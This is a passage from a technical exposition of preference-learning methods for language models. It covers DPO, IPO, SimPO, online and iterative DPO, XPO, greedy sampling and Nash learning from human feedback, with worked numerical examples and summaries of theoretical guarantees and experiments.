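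These weights make training stop in the right place. Suppose judges compare the first and third responses 100 times and prefer the third 88 times. When the implicit rewards differ by 2, each of those 88 comparisons pushes the difference up with weight 0.12, and each of the other 12 pushes it down with weight 0.88. Both sides add up to about 10.5, so they cancel. Without the weights, the 88 comparisons would always push harder than the other 12, and the log-ratios would grow as long as training continued. Rafailov and colleagues found that an unweighted version could make the model's output degenerate.

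### The first comparisons with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues' best-controlled experiment used film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and the true reward, so they could measure reward and KL exactly. Over 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL level. It even beat a version of PPO that used the true reward. That version had no estimation error, so its shortfall must have come from the optimisation. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard PPO was to run well than of how much each method can learn from comparisons.

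On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, the same models' win rates against the reference summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues presented the news result only as initial evidence about generalisation. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

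### What the equivalence requires

The claim that DPO and the two-stage route share an optimum rests on four conditions.

The optimum shared by DPO and the two-stage route is the best policy for the judges' true rewards only if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove a weaker equivalence that holds for any pattern of preferences. If a best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward exists, DPO's optimum is the policy that the two-stage route would reach with that reward. When the labels don't follow the model, this reward only approximates the judges' preferences.

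The equivalence requires the set of available policies to contain that optimum. This holds if a policy can set the probability of every text freely, but a real network has a fixed size and shares its parameters across prompts. When the network cannot represent the optimum, the two routes generally lead to different policies.

The comparisons must also connect all the responses. If judges in the example compare only the first and third, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 2.96 and leaves the second free. The optimal policy has this ratio, but so does a policy with probabilities of 0.025, 0.900 and 0.075, and DPO's loss is the same for both. With unlimited data, it is enough that the source of the compared responses can produce everything the base model can. With finite data, this condition is weak because rare responses remain poorly measured.

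Finally, training must find an exact minimiser of the loss, and some datasets have none. When a minimiser exists for a finite dataset, it matches the two-stage policy built from the rewards that best fit the same data, so sampling error in those rewards also affects DPO.

### Near-certain preferences

Azar and colleagues study that last problem through a more general objective, which they call ΨPO. It replaces the reward with a function of the preference probabilities themselves:

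average of Ψ(P(y beats y′ | x)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The response y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that produced the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The paper's symbol for β is τ. Setting Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds, gives the usual objective, because under the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(x, y) − r(x, y′), and averaging over y′ subtracts the same constant from every response's reward. In the example, with μ equal to the base model, the third response gets 2 − 0.7 = 1.3.

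In this objective, reward is measured in log-odds. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. At 100% the log-odds are infinite. If judges always prefer one response to another, the optimal policy never produces the second, whatever β is, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward.

Small samples of preferences are often unanimous, even though the true preferences rarely are. If 80% of judges would prefer one response, three labels will all agree with the majority about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. For a pair with one label, DPO's loss is −log σ(βz), where z is the difference between the two log-ratios. This loss keeps falling as z grows, without reaching a minimum. It falls to 0.01 when z reaches about 4.6 for β = 1, or 46 for β = 0.1. A larger β slows the drift away from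 the base model but does not stop it.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy problem with three responses and a policy of three adjustable numbers. The dataset held one comparison per pair, and the labels ranked the responses consistently. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top response for every β they tried. By the same logic, DPO drives the probability of a response towards zero if it appears in the data but never wins. This second case is probably more common in real data, since most responses appear only once or twice.

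A language model's log-ratios cannot vary as freely as three separate numbers because they depend on shared parameters. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can therefore limit how large the log-ratios grow. But a large network can often fit every label in its training set, and then the loss does not limit their growth.

The two-stage method uses the same likelihood, so in principle its fitted rewards should diverge too. Azar and colleagues argue that it is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model and leave it underfitted. Suppose underfitting keeps the difference in reward between two responses at 4. With β = 10, the KL penalty then limits the log-ratio difference to 0.4, so the odds of the preferred response rise by a factor of only about 1.5. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

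### IPO and its finite target

Azar and colleagues fix this by choosing Ψ(q) = q, which gives identity preference optimisation (IPO). The objective becomes the policy's win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. At the optimum, the log-ratio difference between two responses is the difference between their average win rates against μ, divided by β. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this log-ratio difference cannot exceed 1/β.

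The training loss takes a little more work, because a label shows only which of two responses won, and the formula calls for average win rates. Azar and colleagues show that one can use each comparison twice. Taken in one order it is a win, with a target of 1/β for the log-ratio difference z. Taken in the other order it is a loss, with a target of 0. Adding the two squared errors and dropping a constant leaves

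L_IPO(π) = average over comparisons of (z − 1/(2β))².

Every comparison therefore has the same finite target. The loss penalizes overshooting it as much as falling short by the same amount, so z stays finite even when the preference is unanimous.

If two responses each have a base probability of 50% and judges always prefer the first, the target at β = 1 is 0.5. The odds of the first response then become e^0.5, or 1.65 to 1, so the policy returns it 62% of the time. This share is 51% at β = 10 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. Under DPO, it tends to 100% at all three values of β.

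The same value of β has quite different effects in the two methods. In the running example with β = 1, IPO's optimum is 0.427, 0.317 and 0.256, much closer to the base model than DPO's. The third response beats a random base-model response 76% of the time and the first does so 35% of the time, so their log-ratios differ by only 0.41 under IPO, compared with 2 under DPO. IPO needs a β of about 0.2 to separate them by 2. IPO also doesn't solve the problem of unconnected responses. Azar and colleagues prove that its optimum is unique when the data source and the base model can produce the same responses, and give an example with infinitely many optima when this condition fails.

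### Other losses

Many direct methods follow the same template. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) describes them by the loss applied to each comparison, the distribution that divides the policy's probabilities, and any extra constraint. In the table, z is the preferred response's log-ratio minus the other's. For methods without a base-model term, z is the preferred response's log-probability minus the other's.

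| Method | Loss per comparison | Base model in z? | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βz) | Yes | None |
| IPO | (z − 1/(2β))² | Yes | None |
| SLiC-HF | max(τ − z, 0) | No | Keeps the base model's responses likely |
| CPO | −log σ(βz) | No | Keeps preferred responses likely |
| SimPO | −log σ(βz̄ − γ), with z̄ computed per token | No | None |

SLiC-HF, which Yao Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, uses a hinge loss. For each comparison, the gradient with respect to z is constant while z is below the margin τ and zero once z passes it. This prevents the endless growth of z seen with the logistic loss, but it also discards information about how strong a preference is. The average hinge loss is smallest at z = τ whether 60% or 90% of judges prefer one response. An extra term in the loss keeps the policy near the base model.

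SimPO removes the base model from the loss and divides each log-probability by the response's length in tokens. Its implicit reward is

(β / |y|) · log π(y | x),

where |y| is the length. One reason for the change is that DPO trains a ratio, whereas a model generates text according to its probabilities, and the two can rank responses differently. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes this mismatch as frequent in DPO. It appears in the running example at β = 2, where the optimal policy gives the first response a probability of 0.325 and the second 0.322, although the second has the higher reward. This is the correct answer to the regularised problem, because the base model favoured the first response. It matters mainly if the model is then asked for its single most likely response.

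Dividing by length keeps longer responses from starting at a disadvantage. A response of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 totals −100, while one of 50 tokens with the same average totals −50. Without the division, the longer response would start 50 lower, and a judge's mild preference for it would push the model very strongly towards it. According to *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, the purpose is to stop the model from drifting towards long but poor responses. The margin γ keeps more weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, since a comparison's weight drops below one half only when the difference in implicit rewards exceeds γ.

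*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that its method consistently outperformed earlier ones. The method also uses less memory than DPO as usually implemented, though the paper notes that DPO could use as little if developers ran the base model over the data separately. Because SimPO drops the base model, DPO's derivation no longer applies. If DPO's loss used plain log-probabilities in place of the ratios, its optimum would be proportional to exp(r/β), as if every possible text had been equally likely to begin with. In the example, this gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 at β = 1. Across all possible texts, it would produce mostly nonsense, because nonsensical texts vastly outnumber sensible ones. In practice, such methods start from a sensible model and stop long before reaching that optimum.

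Other variants keep the base model but change the penalty. KL belongs to a family called f-divergences, which average some convex function f of the ratio u = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the base model's responses. KL uses f(u) = u log u. For a general f, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

r(x, y) = β f′(u) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant again cancels between two responses, so each f yields its own version of DPO. With the χ² divergence, f′(u) = u − 1, so if two responses' rewards differ by 2 at β = 1, their policy-to-reference probability ratios also differ by 2. With KL, one ratio is 7.4 times the other. In the example, the optimal policy under χ² gives the three responses probabilities of 0.15, 0.39 and 0.46.

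The formula holds only where the optimal probability is above zero. KL guarantees this because the slope of u log u falls without limit as u approaches zero. The χ² divergence allows probabilities of zero, and at β = 0.5 the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0, 0.36 and 0.64, so the first response's reward can no longer be recovered from the policy. Huang and colleagues avoid this in their χ²-based method by keeping a logarithmic term alongside the χ² term.

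### Curvature and what it buys

Agarwal and colleagues also prove a guarantee, covering several of these losses, on the policy's distance from a benchmark π*, the policy that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO, π* is the optimum of the regularised objective if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but for other losses it may be a different policy.

Suppose the trained policy's expected loss is within ε of the minimum. Then, up to constant factors, the average of log(π*(y | x) / π(y | x)) over the benchmark's own responses is at most

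√(Cε / c) + e^R · Cε / c.

Here C measures how well the data cover the benchmark's responses, and R is the largest log-ratio difference that the candidate policies can produce. The new quantity c is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes near the optimum. The guarantee requires that π* be among the candidates and that the preference probability can be recovered from the loss's minimum, which excludes the hinge loss.

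Curvature matters in the proof because, when the loss is sharply curved, a small excess loss ε is possible only if the policy's log-ratio differences on the data are close to the right ones. If the loss were flat, they could be far off and barely increase the loss. Coverage extends this accuracy from the data to the benchmark's responses, and accurate log-probabilities there mean a small distance between the policies.

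The curvature of the logistic loss with respect to βz is the slope of the logistic curve, which shrinks exponentially at large differences, just as in the error bounds for reward models. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so the bound is better for IPO in this respect. But π* exists under the squared loss only if preference probabilities rise linearly with the difference in rewards, which is a less plausible assumption. In the running example, the second response beats the first by 23 percentage points more than an even chance, and the third beats the second by the same amount. A linear relationship would put the third 46 points above even against the first, but the Bradley–Terry figure is 38.

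To test the prediction, Agarwal and colleagues trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used the logistic and squared losses, each with and without the base-model term, and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the trained models' summaries with the starting model's. All four versions improved at first. The logistic-loss versions peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while the squared-loss versions kept most of their gains.

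| Loss | Base-model term | Log-ratio difference at the end | Curvature there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | No | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | Yes | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | No | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The log-ratio differences are averages over the last batch of training data, and the curvature is again in terms of βz. These values fit Azar and colleagues' account of a logistic loss with no finite target, but they support the bound only loosely. With R at 73, the factor e^R is about 10^31, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the logistic runs, though it doesn't predict that they will fail either. The probabilities of the preferred responses also fell sharply in those runs, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this caused the collapse. Stopping training at the peak would have prevented the collapse, so the experiment favours the squared loss mainly for stability.

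Dropping the base-model term made the squared-loss policy slightly but consistently worse. With the logistic loss, dropping the term made no visible difference when Gemini compared each version with the starting model. When Gemini compared the two versions directly, it slightly preferred the one without the term early on and strongly preferred the one with it after about 5,000 steps, but by then both were producing bad summaries. The evidence for keeping the base model in the loss therefore comes mostly from the squared-loss runs, on one task with one fairly small model.

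## Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes

Reward modelling and DPO can both run on one fixed set of comparisons. In iterative methods, developers also ask judges to compare responses from the current policy during training. They do this because training often moves a policy towards responses that the original data barely covered, and the new labels let developers check how judges rate those responses.

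In the earlier example with four responses, one unlucky label made the two worst responses look best. The fitted rewards imply that the first response beats the third 81% of the time, but the true rate is 29%. Twenty new comparisons of these two responses would probably expose the mistake, since the first should win about 6 of them, not the 16 implied by the fitted rewards.

The choice of pairs matters too. Suppose the base model gives each of the four responses a probability of 25%, and β = 0.1. The policy fitted after the unlucky label then almost always returns the first or second response, so comparing two of its samples nearly always reveals nothing about the error. If one response comes from the policy and the other from the base model, half the pairs are useful. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that when β is small, drawing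 both responses from the current policy can stop an algorithm from exploring, even if the base model covers everything well.

### New responses and new labels

PPO and REBEL already generate new responses in every round, but a frozen reward model scores them. The new responses help the policy reach the reward model's optimum but add no information about what judges want. In the four-response example, every new copy of the first response would get the same mistaken score of 1.46. HyPO, the modified direct method of Song and colleagues, also generates new, unlabeled responses, but uses them only to estimate the KL penalty.

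Labels from another model add new information only if that model draws on more than the old comparisons. A reward model fitted to those comparisons can only reproduce the information in them. A stronger language model, or a reward model trained on other data, can add new information, but its labels also include its own errors.

### Iterative DPO

The simplest online method repeats DPO on a growing dataset:

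1. The current policy, at first the base model, generates two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Judges, or a model in their place, mark the better response in each pair.
3. Developers add these comparisons to the ones they already have.
4. They minimise the DPO loss on the whole dataset, and the result becomes the current policy for the next round.

In theoretical work, "online DPO" usually means collecting one new pair per round. "Iterative DPO" collects a large batch in each round and often runs for only about three rounds.

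Xiong and colleagues keep the original base model in the loss in every round. A version published at about the same time by Hoang Tran and colleagues replaces it with the previous round's policy. With this change, as with REBEL, each round that is solved exactly takes the policy further from the base model, and after K such rounds the original penalty is in effect K times weaker.

There is some evidence that the drift does harm, though the measured differences are small. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, ran REBEL for five rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version of REBEL that subtracts part of the reward already built into the policy was still improving at the end, when it reached 44.1%.

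Xiong and colleagues also use a separate policy to generate the second response in each pair. The main policy, which generates the first response, maximises the fitted regularised objective. The algorithm chooses the second policy, called the enhancer, to make the comparison as uncertain as possible given the data so far. For linear rewards, this uncertainty has the same form as u(π), which the pessimistic method uses to steer the policy away from poorly measured responses. Here the algorithm uses the enhancer to generate such responses so that judges can measure them.

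The practical version uses variants of the main policy as the enhancer. Starting from Zephyr-SFT-7B, it reached a win rate of 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The theoretical guarantee requires much more than practitioners do. According to Kim and colleagues, it needs batches of order d/ε² comparisons and a number of rounds that grows at least in proportion to d, the number of features, which means thousands of rounds when there are thousands of features.

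### Online and offline training compared

In 2024, Yunhao Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared online and offline training and found a clear advantage for online training. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain this advantage on its own.

Kim and colleagues later ran a controlled comparison of online and offline training on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, with all labels supplied by a Pythia reward model with 6.9 billion parameters. The online runs generated and labelled a new dataset in each of five rounds. The offline runs made five passes over the dataset from the first round. GPT-5-mini then compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's. Over five repetitions, online DPO improved steadily, while offline DPO stopped improving after the first pass and then got somewhat worse.

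The general chat experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used a different reward model for the labels. The length-adjusted win rate began at 32.0%. Offline DPO raised it to 41.3% after three passes over its data, while online DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% in successive rounds. The two methods were about equal on broader tests, though offline DPO did slightly better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods (57.2% against 55.5%).

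These results favour fresh labels, but they do not isolate the effect of freshness. In the summarisation test, the online runs received five times as many labels, so part of the gain may come from quantity. A fairer test would give offline training the same number of labels, using comparisons from the base model. On chat, the gap of about 4 points is not much larger than the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which Xie and colleagues say can change win rates by 3 to 4 points.

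### When the policy never finds the good response

Sampling from the current policy works only if the policy sometimes produces good responses. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 0 and 1, the base model gives the better one about once in 270,000 attempts, and β = 0.01. The closed-form solution multiplies the odds of the better response by e^100, so the optimal policy returns it almost every time. But until online DPO samples the better response, both responses in every pair are the same, so the labels carry no information and the policy doesn't change. After 134,000 rounds, there is still a 37% chance that the better response has never appeared.

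Xie and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. For any β below about 0.087, there is a base model with which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the optimum on the regularised objective for ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds, and the probability of this does not shrink as β does. The bound is about 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The same conclusion holds for iterative DPO and for DPO on a fixed dataset.

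### Adding optimism to DPO

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, adds one term to the DPO loss. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other, written ỹ, from the base model. The next policy minimises

α · Σ log π(ỹ | x) − Σ log σ(r_π(x, y_w) − r_π(x, y_l)),

where both sums run over all comparisons so far, r_π is the implicit reward and α > 0 sets the strength of the new term. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first rewards a policy for making the base model's responses less likely.

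This is a form of optimism, the old reinforcement learning principle of acting on the most favourable view that the data still allow. The policy earns a high reward if that view is right, and otherwise the next label helps to correct it. Optimism is connected to log π(ỹ | x) through the closed-form solution, in which the highest objective value attainable on a prompt, β log Z(x), equals the reward of ỹ minus its implicit reward under the optimal policy. For a given reward, a lower probability on ỹ goes with a higher attainable value, so the new term favours policies that imply that there are better responses than the base model's usual ones.

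When judges in the three-response example have compared only the first and third responses, the DPO loss is the same for the true optimum and for a policy that returns the untested second response 90% of the time, so it gives no incentive to test that response. The XPO loss is lower for the second policy because it adds a term that decreases with the average of log π(ỹ), which is −1.36 for the optimum and −2.39 for the other policy. The other policy's implicit rewards predict that the second response beats the first 98% of the time. Judges will prefer it only 73% of the time, and further rounds of comparisons correct the overestimate.

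Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the optimal regularised policy is among the candidates and that no candidate's log-ratio to the base model exceeds V/β in size. With a suitable α, Xie and colleagues prove that the best policy found in T rounds falls short of the optimum, on the regularised objective, by at most a constant times

(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²(T) / T),

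with probability at least 1 − δ, where R is the upper limit of the reward. Leaving out R, V and smaller logarithms, about C_cov · log|Π| / ε² comparisons suffice for a gap of ε.

The quantity C_cov, the coverability coefficient, is

C_cov = minimum over sources μ of the largest ratio π(y | x) / μ(y | x), over all candidate policies and responses.

Coverage by the base model fixes μ at π_ref. Coverability, C_cov, instead uses the source of responses that best covers the candidates, even if nobody knows that source. For the five policies in the first section's table, the largest ratio to the base model is 5, but a source with probabilities of 0.27, 0.18 and 0.55 reduces the largest ratio to 1.82. In the two-response example, the ratio to the base model is about 270,000, but C_cov is at most 2, because no policy's ratio to a source that returns each response half the time can exceed 2.

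Coverability is small only when the candidate policies overlap. If the class contains, for each of N texts, a policy that always returns that text, then C_cov is at least N, and an optimistic algorithm still has to try an enormous number of texts when N is large. The theorem therefore helps if training mostly shifts probability between a modest number of kinds of response, but nobody has measured C_cov for a real language model. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the new loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as β shrinks.

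The XPO experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three rounds of labels from a preference model. The model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.1% to 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO on the same amount of data. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO 24.9. Both leads are within the variation between random seeds. XPO also scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 76.0% to iterative DPO's 72.9%. The experiment shows that XPO's extra term is practical at this scale, but it is weak evidence that the term improves the result.

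### Faster rates from the KL penalty

The number of comparisons in XPO's guarantee grows like 1/ε², as in most earlier theorems. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, show that for small gaps on the regularised objective this is pessimistic. Earlier proofs bounded the gap by the average reward error. But the regularised objective is flat at its maximum, so a small reward error moves the policy slightly and costs even less. Zhao and colleagues prove that the gap is at most

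(1/β) · (average squared reward error),

where the average is over responses from a policy between the fitted optimum and the true one.

In the running example, the gap is 0.046 when the third response's estimated reward is 0.61 too low. Halving the error to 0.31 reduces the gap to 0.012, about a quarter of its previous size. Reward errors shrink like 1/√n, so the gap can shrink like 1/n.

To exploit this, the data must cover the responses of policies near the optimum. Zhao and colleagues collect them in two stages:

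1. Judges compare responses from the base model, and developers fit a reward model and compute its optimal policy.
2. Judges compare new responses from this intermediate policy. Developers refit the reward model on all the data and compute the final policy.

The first stage only needs to bring the reward error below β on every response. Policies between the fitted and true optimum then make any response at most e^4 (about 55) times as likely as the intermediate policy does. The second batch therefore covers these policies well, even if the base model covered them poorly.

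With η = 1/β and a fixed reward range, the total number of comparisons is of order max(η²D², η/ε), up to logarithms. The coverage coefficient D² is the largest squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions on any one response, divided by their average squared disagreement on the base model's responses, after removing differences that depend only on the prompt. Earlier bounds multiplied the coverage coefficient by 1/ε², but here the coverage term η²D² does not grow as ε shrinks.

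Zhao and colleagues also prove that, for β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm needs at least on the order of min(η/ε, 1/ε²) times the logarithm of the size of the reward class in comparisons on some problem. This lower bound matches the part of the upper bound that depends on ε when ε is small.

At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, η/ε is 10,000 and 1/ε² is 1,000,000. These figures omit constants and the factors for reward range and class size. At ε = 0.1 both equal 100, and the new rate has an advantage only when ε is below β. The other term, η²D², depends on coverage and can also cancel the gain. At β = 0.1 it equals 100·D². For linear rewards, a well-chosen source of responses can reduce D² to the order of the number of features, so with 4,096 features this term would be about 400,000.

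The rate applies only to the regularised gap, which equals β times the KL divergence from the optimum. A gap of 0.001 at β = 0.1 is therefore a divergence of 0.01 nats. If rewards span a range of 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average rewards of the learned and optimal policies could still differ by as much as 0.07. The fast rate therefore gives a much weaker guarantee for reward alone.

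### Sampling without optimism

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, show that an algorithm can dispense with optimism and still get the fast rate. In each round, their method draws one response from the current policy and one from the base model, fits the preferences by maximum likelihood and takes the optimal policy for that fit at face value. Over T rounds, the regularised gaps add up to at most a constant times

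e^(1/β) · d_E · log(N·T/δ).

N is the number of candidate reward functions. The eluder dimension, d_E, measures how often new comparisons can still reveal disagreements between candidates that fit the earlier comparisons. If d_E grows slowly with T, the average gap shrinks roughly like 1/T.

The method needs no optimism because the KL penalty forces exploration. When rewards are between 0 and 1, every optimal policy gives each response a probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of the base model's. Responses sampled from the base model therefore always carry some information about every candidate optimal policy.

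This result is compatible with the proof that online DPO can fail without deliberate exploration because of the factor e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.01. Greedy sampling is efficient as T grows with β fixed, while XPO matters when β is small. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used six responses and β = 1, greedy sampling had only slightly larger cumulative losses than optimism. The theory gives little reason to expect a large difference at that β.

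### Coverage that improves from round to round

Xiong et al., Xie et al. and Zhao et al. all rely on a measure of coverage that stays fixed during training. Kim et al. instead analyse how the current policy's coverage changes. In their setting, a policy's log-ratios to the base model are weighted sums of known features. Each round of online DPO draws both responses from the current policy and, unlike the usual iterative DPO, fits only the newest batch.

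Let r_k be the distance between the policy's weights and the optimal weights after round k, and let C(r) be the worst coverage of the optimum by any policy within distance r. For a batch of n comparisons, and leaving out several factors, the next distance satisfies

r_(k+1)² ≤ C(r_k) / n.

A policy closer to the optimum covers it better, so its next batch is more informative. For example, suppose C(r) = e^(2r), which is always an upper bound, with n = 1,000 comparisons per round and a starting distance of 3. The initial coverage coefficient is 403, and the distance falls to 0.63, 0.060 and 0.034 over three rounds. With all 3,000 comparisons drawn from the base model, the same formula gives a distance of 0.37, and reaching 0.034 this way would take about 360,000 comparisons.

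Kim and colleagues prove that the separation exists in the worst case. Any method restricted to base-model pairs needs at least on the order of C/ε² comparisons to bring the weights within ε of the optimum, where C is the initial coverage coefficient. If the rewards are bounded, online DPO needs about the larger of R_w²/ε² and C·log(R_w/ε), where R_w is the initial distance. The first batch must still contain on the order of C comparisons, because it comes from the base model. Improving coverage speeds up learning once good responses appear, but it does not help find the first one.

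The analysis also suggests that, under a further condition on C(r), the best plan is to collect a large first batch of labels, when coverage is poor, then smaller batches, and then a large final batch for precision. Kim and colleagues propose another method that takes half its responses from a fixed source designed to cover every feature direction. It needs only two rounds and avoids the coverage coefficient. But designing that source requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for long texts.

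### What the proofs assume about the labeller

| Method | Source of the responses | Assumed labels | Exponential factor in the number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Current policy and base model | Bradley–Terry | e^(4R) |
| Two-stage sampling | Base model, then intermediate policy | Bradley–Terry | e^R |
| Greedy sampling | Current policy and base model | Any fixed preference probabilities | e^(1/β), for rewards from 0 to 1 |
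| Online DPO (Kim and colleagues) | Current policy | Bradley–Terry | e^(4R) |

Greedy sampling requires the weakest assumption about preferences. Wu and colleagues prove a version of its guarantee that allows preferences to be cyclic. The target is then the equilibrium of a game between two policies, which is also the idea behind self-play methods. The guarantee still requires the true preference probabilities to be among the candidates.

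Online collection offers limited protection when these assumptions fail. Kim and colleagues note that their bounds gain an extra error term if the optimal policy lies outside the class. They also study training directly on a reward model's score differences instead of on random labels generated from them. This removes the labelling noise, and the error in the implicit rewards shrinks like 1/n down to a floor set by the reward model's own error.

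A biased labeller is a more serious problem, because the policy converges to what the labeller prefers. Suppose an AI judge in the running example overrates the first response by 3, so it labels comparisons as if the rewards were 3, 1 and 2. With unlimited fresh labels and β = 1, training ends at probabilities of 0.81, 0.07 and 0.12. The true average reward is 0.31, less than half the base model's 0.70.

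### Comparing responses of similar quality

The factors e^R and e^(4R) come from comparisons that one response is almost certain to win. XPO and greedy sampling always draw one response from the base model, so as the policy improves, its responses win almost every time, and each label provides less information about how much better they are.

Better-matched pairs avoid this. Measuring a reward difference of 10 directly, with a standard error of 0.5, takes about 88,000 comparisons. If intermediate responses divide the difference into five steps of 2, measuring each step with 190 comparisons gives the same accuracy for the total with only about 950 comparisons. The reduction in comparisons grows exponentially with the difference, provided that the intermediate responses exist and the algorithm can find them.

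Mingyu Chen and colleagues turned this idea into an online algorithm in 2025. Their method repeatedly replaces the source of the second response with its own improved policy, so the second responses get better as training proceeds. They prove that the number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the reward range, rather than exponentially. The proof still assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the method saves few comparisons when the reward range is small.

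### The cost of fresh labels

Human labels cost money and take time, and an online method cannot start its next round until they arrive. Zhao and colleagues present their two-stage design partly as a way to reduce this expense and delay, since developers return to the judges only once. Most of the experiments use models as labellers instead of people, so they provide little evidence of how many human labels online training would save.

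Labels collected during training are also harder to reuse. Xie and colleagues' experiment used three sets of about 20,000 prompts with one labelled pair each, or roughly 60,000 labels. If each human comparison is assumed to cost one dollar, one training run requires $60,000 of labels. A team that tries ten settings of β on a fixed dataset can use the same labels for all ten. With online collection, each setting produces a different policy and different responses, so the team would have to buy new labels for every setting from the second round onwards.

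## Replacing the reward with win rates or a target distribution

Most of the guarantees so far assume that all the labels come from one hidden reward. Even without that assumption, there is some probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers one response to another for the same prompt, and developers can estimate this probability directly from enough labels. The argument for dropping the reward is that training should aim at something these probabilities define, such as a high win rate, rather than a score that may not exist.

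### A cycle that no reward fits

Suppose a third of judges rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two thirds of the judges prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward can represent this cycle. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward. Two-stage training then leaves the base model unchanged, whatever β is.

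The fit can be worse if judges see only some of the pairs. With labels only on A against B and on B against C, the fitted rewards imply that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes fitting a preference model, which takes both responses as input and returns the probability that the first wins. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fitted probability for a pair does not depend on how often the other pairs appear. Learning that C usually beats A still requires labels on that pair.

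Win rates do single out one policy in this example. If a policy returns A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the three responses beat it with probabilities

A: 1/2 + (b − c)/6, B: 1/2 + (c − a)/6, C: 1/2 + (a − b)/6.

The three differences add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, some response wins more than half the time. They are all zero only for the equal mixture, which ties with every response and therefore with every policy.

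Munos and colleagues use a similar cycle to argue that this solution is also more stable. If the first group of judges grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, the policy that no response beats returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. The fitted reward is now very slightly higher for A than for B or C, so a policy that maximises reward alone returns A every time, and another small change in the population could switch it to B or C. A KL penalty reduces this contrast. With β = 0.1 and a base model that returns each response equally often, the two-stage optimum makes A only about 1.3 times as likely as C.

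### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) maximises a policy's lowest win rate over all possible opponents. This is a symmetric game between two policies, in which each policy's payoff is its win rate against the other. Because of the symmetry, the best guaranteed win rate is one half, and a policy that achieves it is a Nash equilibrium. IPO, by contrast, maximises the win rate against a fixed source of responses.

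Win rate and average reward can rank two policies differently even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, as Munos and colleagues point out. Suppose one policy always returns a response with reward 1. Another returns a response with reward 10 a fifth of the time and a response with reward 0 the rest of the time. The second policy's average reward is twice as high, but the first policy wins 58% of comparisons between them.

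To keep the solution near the base model, Munos and colleagues penalise both players:

P_β(π beats π′) = P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The paper writes τ for β. The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* gives the reason: the 2026 paper notes that the KL terms make the payoff strictly concave in the first policy and strictly convex in the second. Applying the closed-form solution to each player shows that the equilibrium π_eq satisfies

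π_eq(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y beats π_eq) / β).

This is the familiar formula with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against the equilibrium itself.
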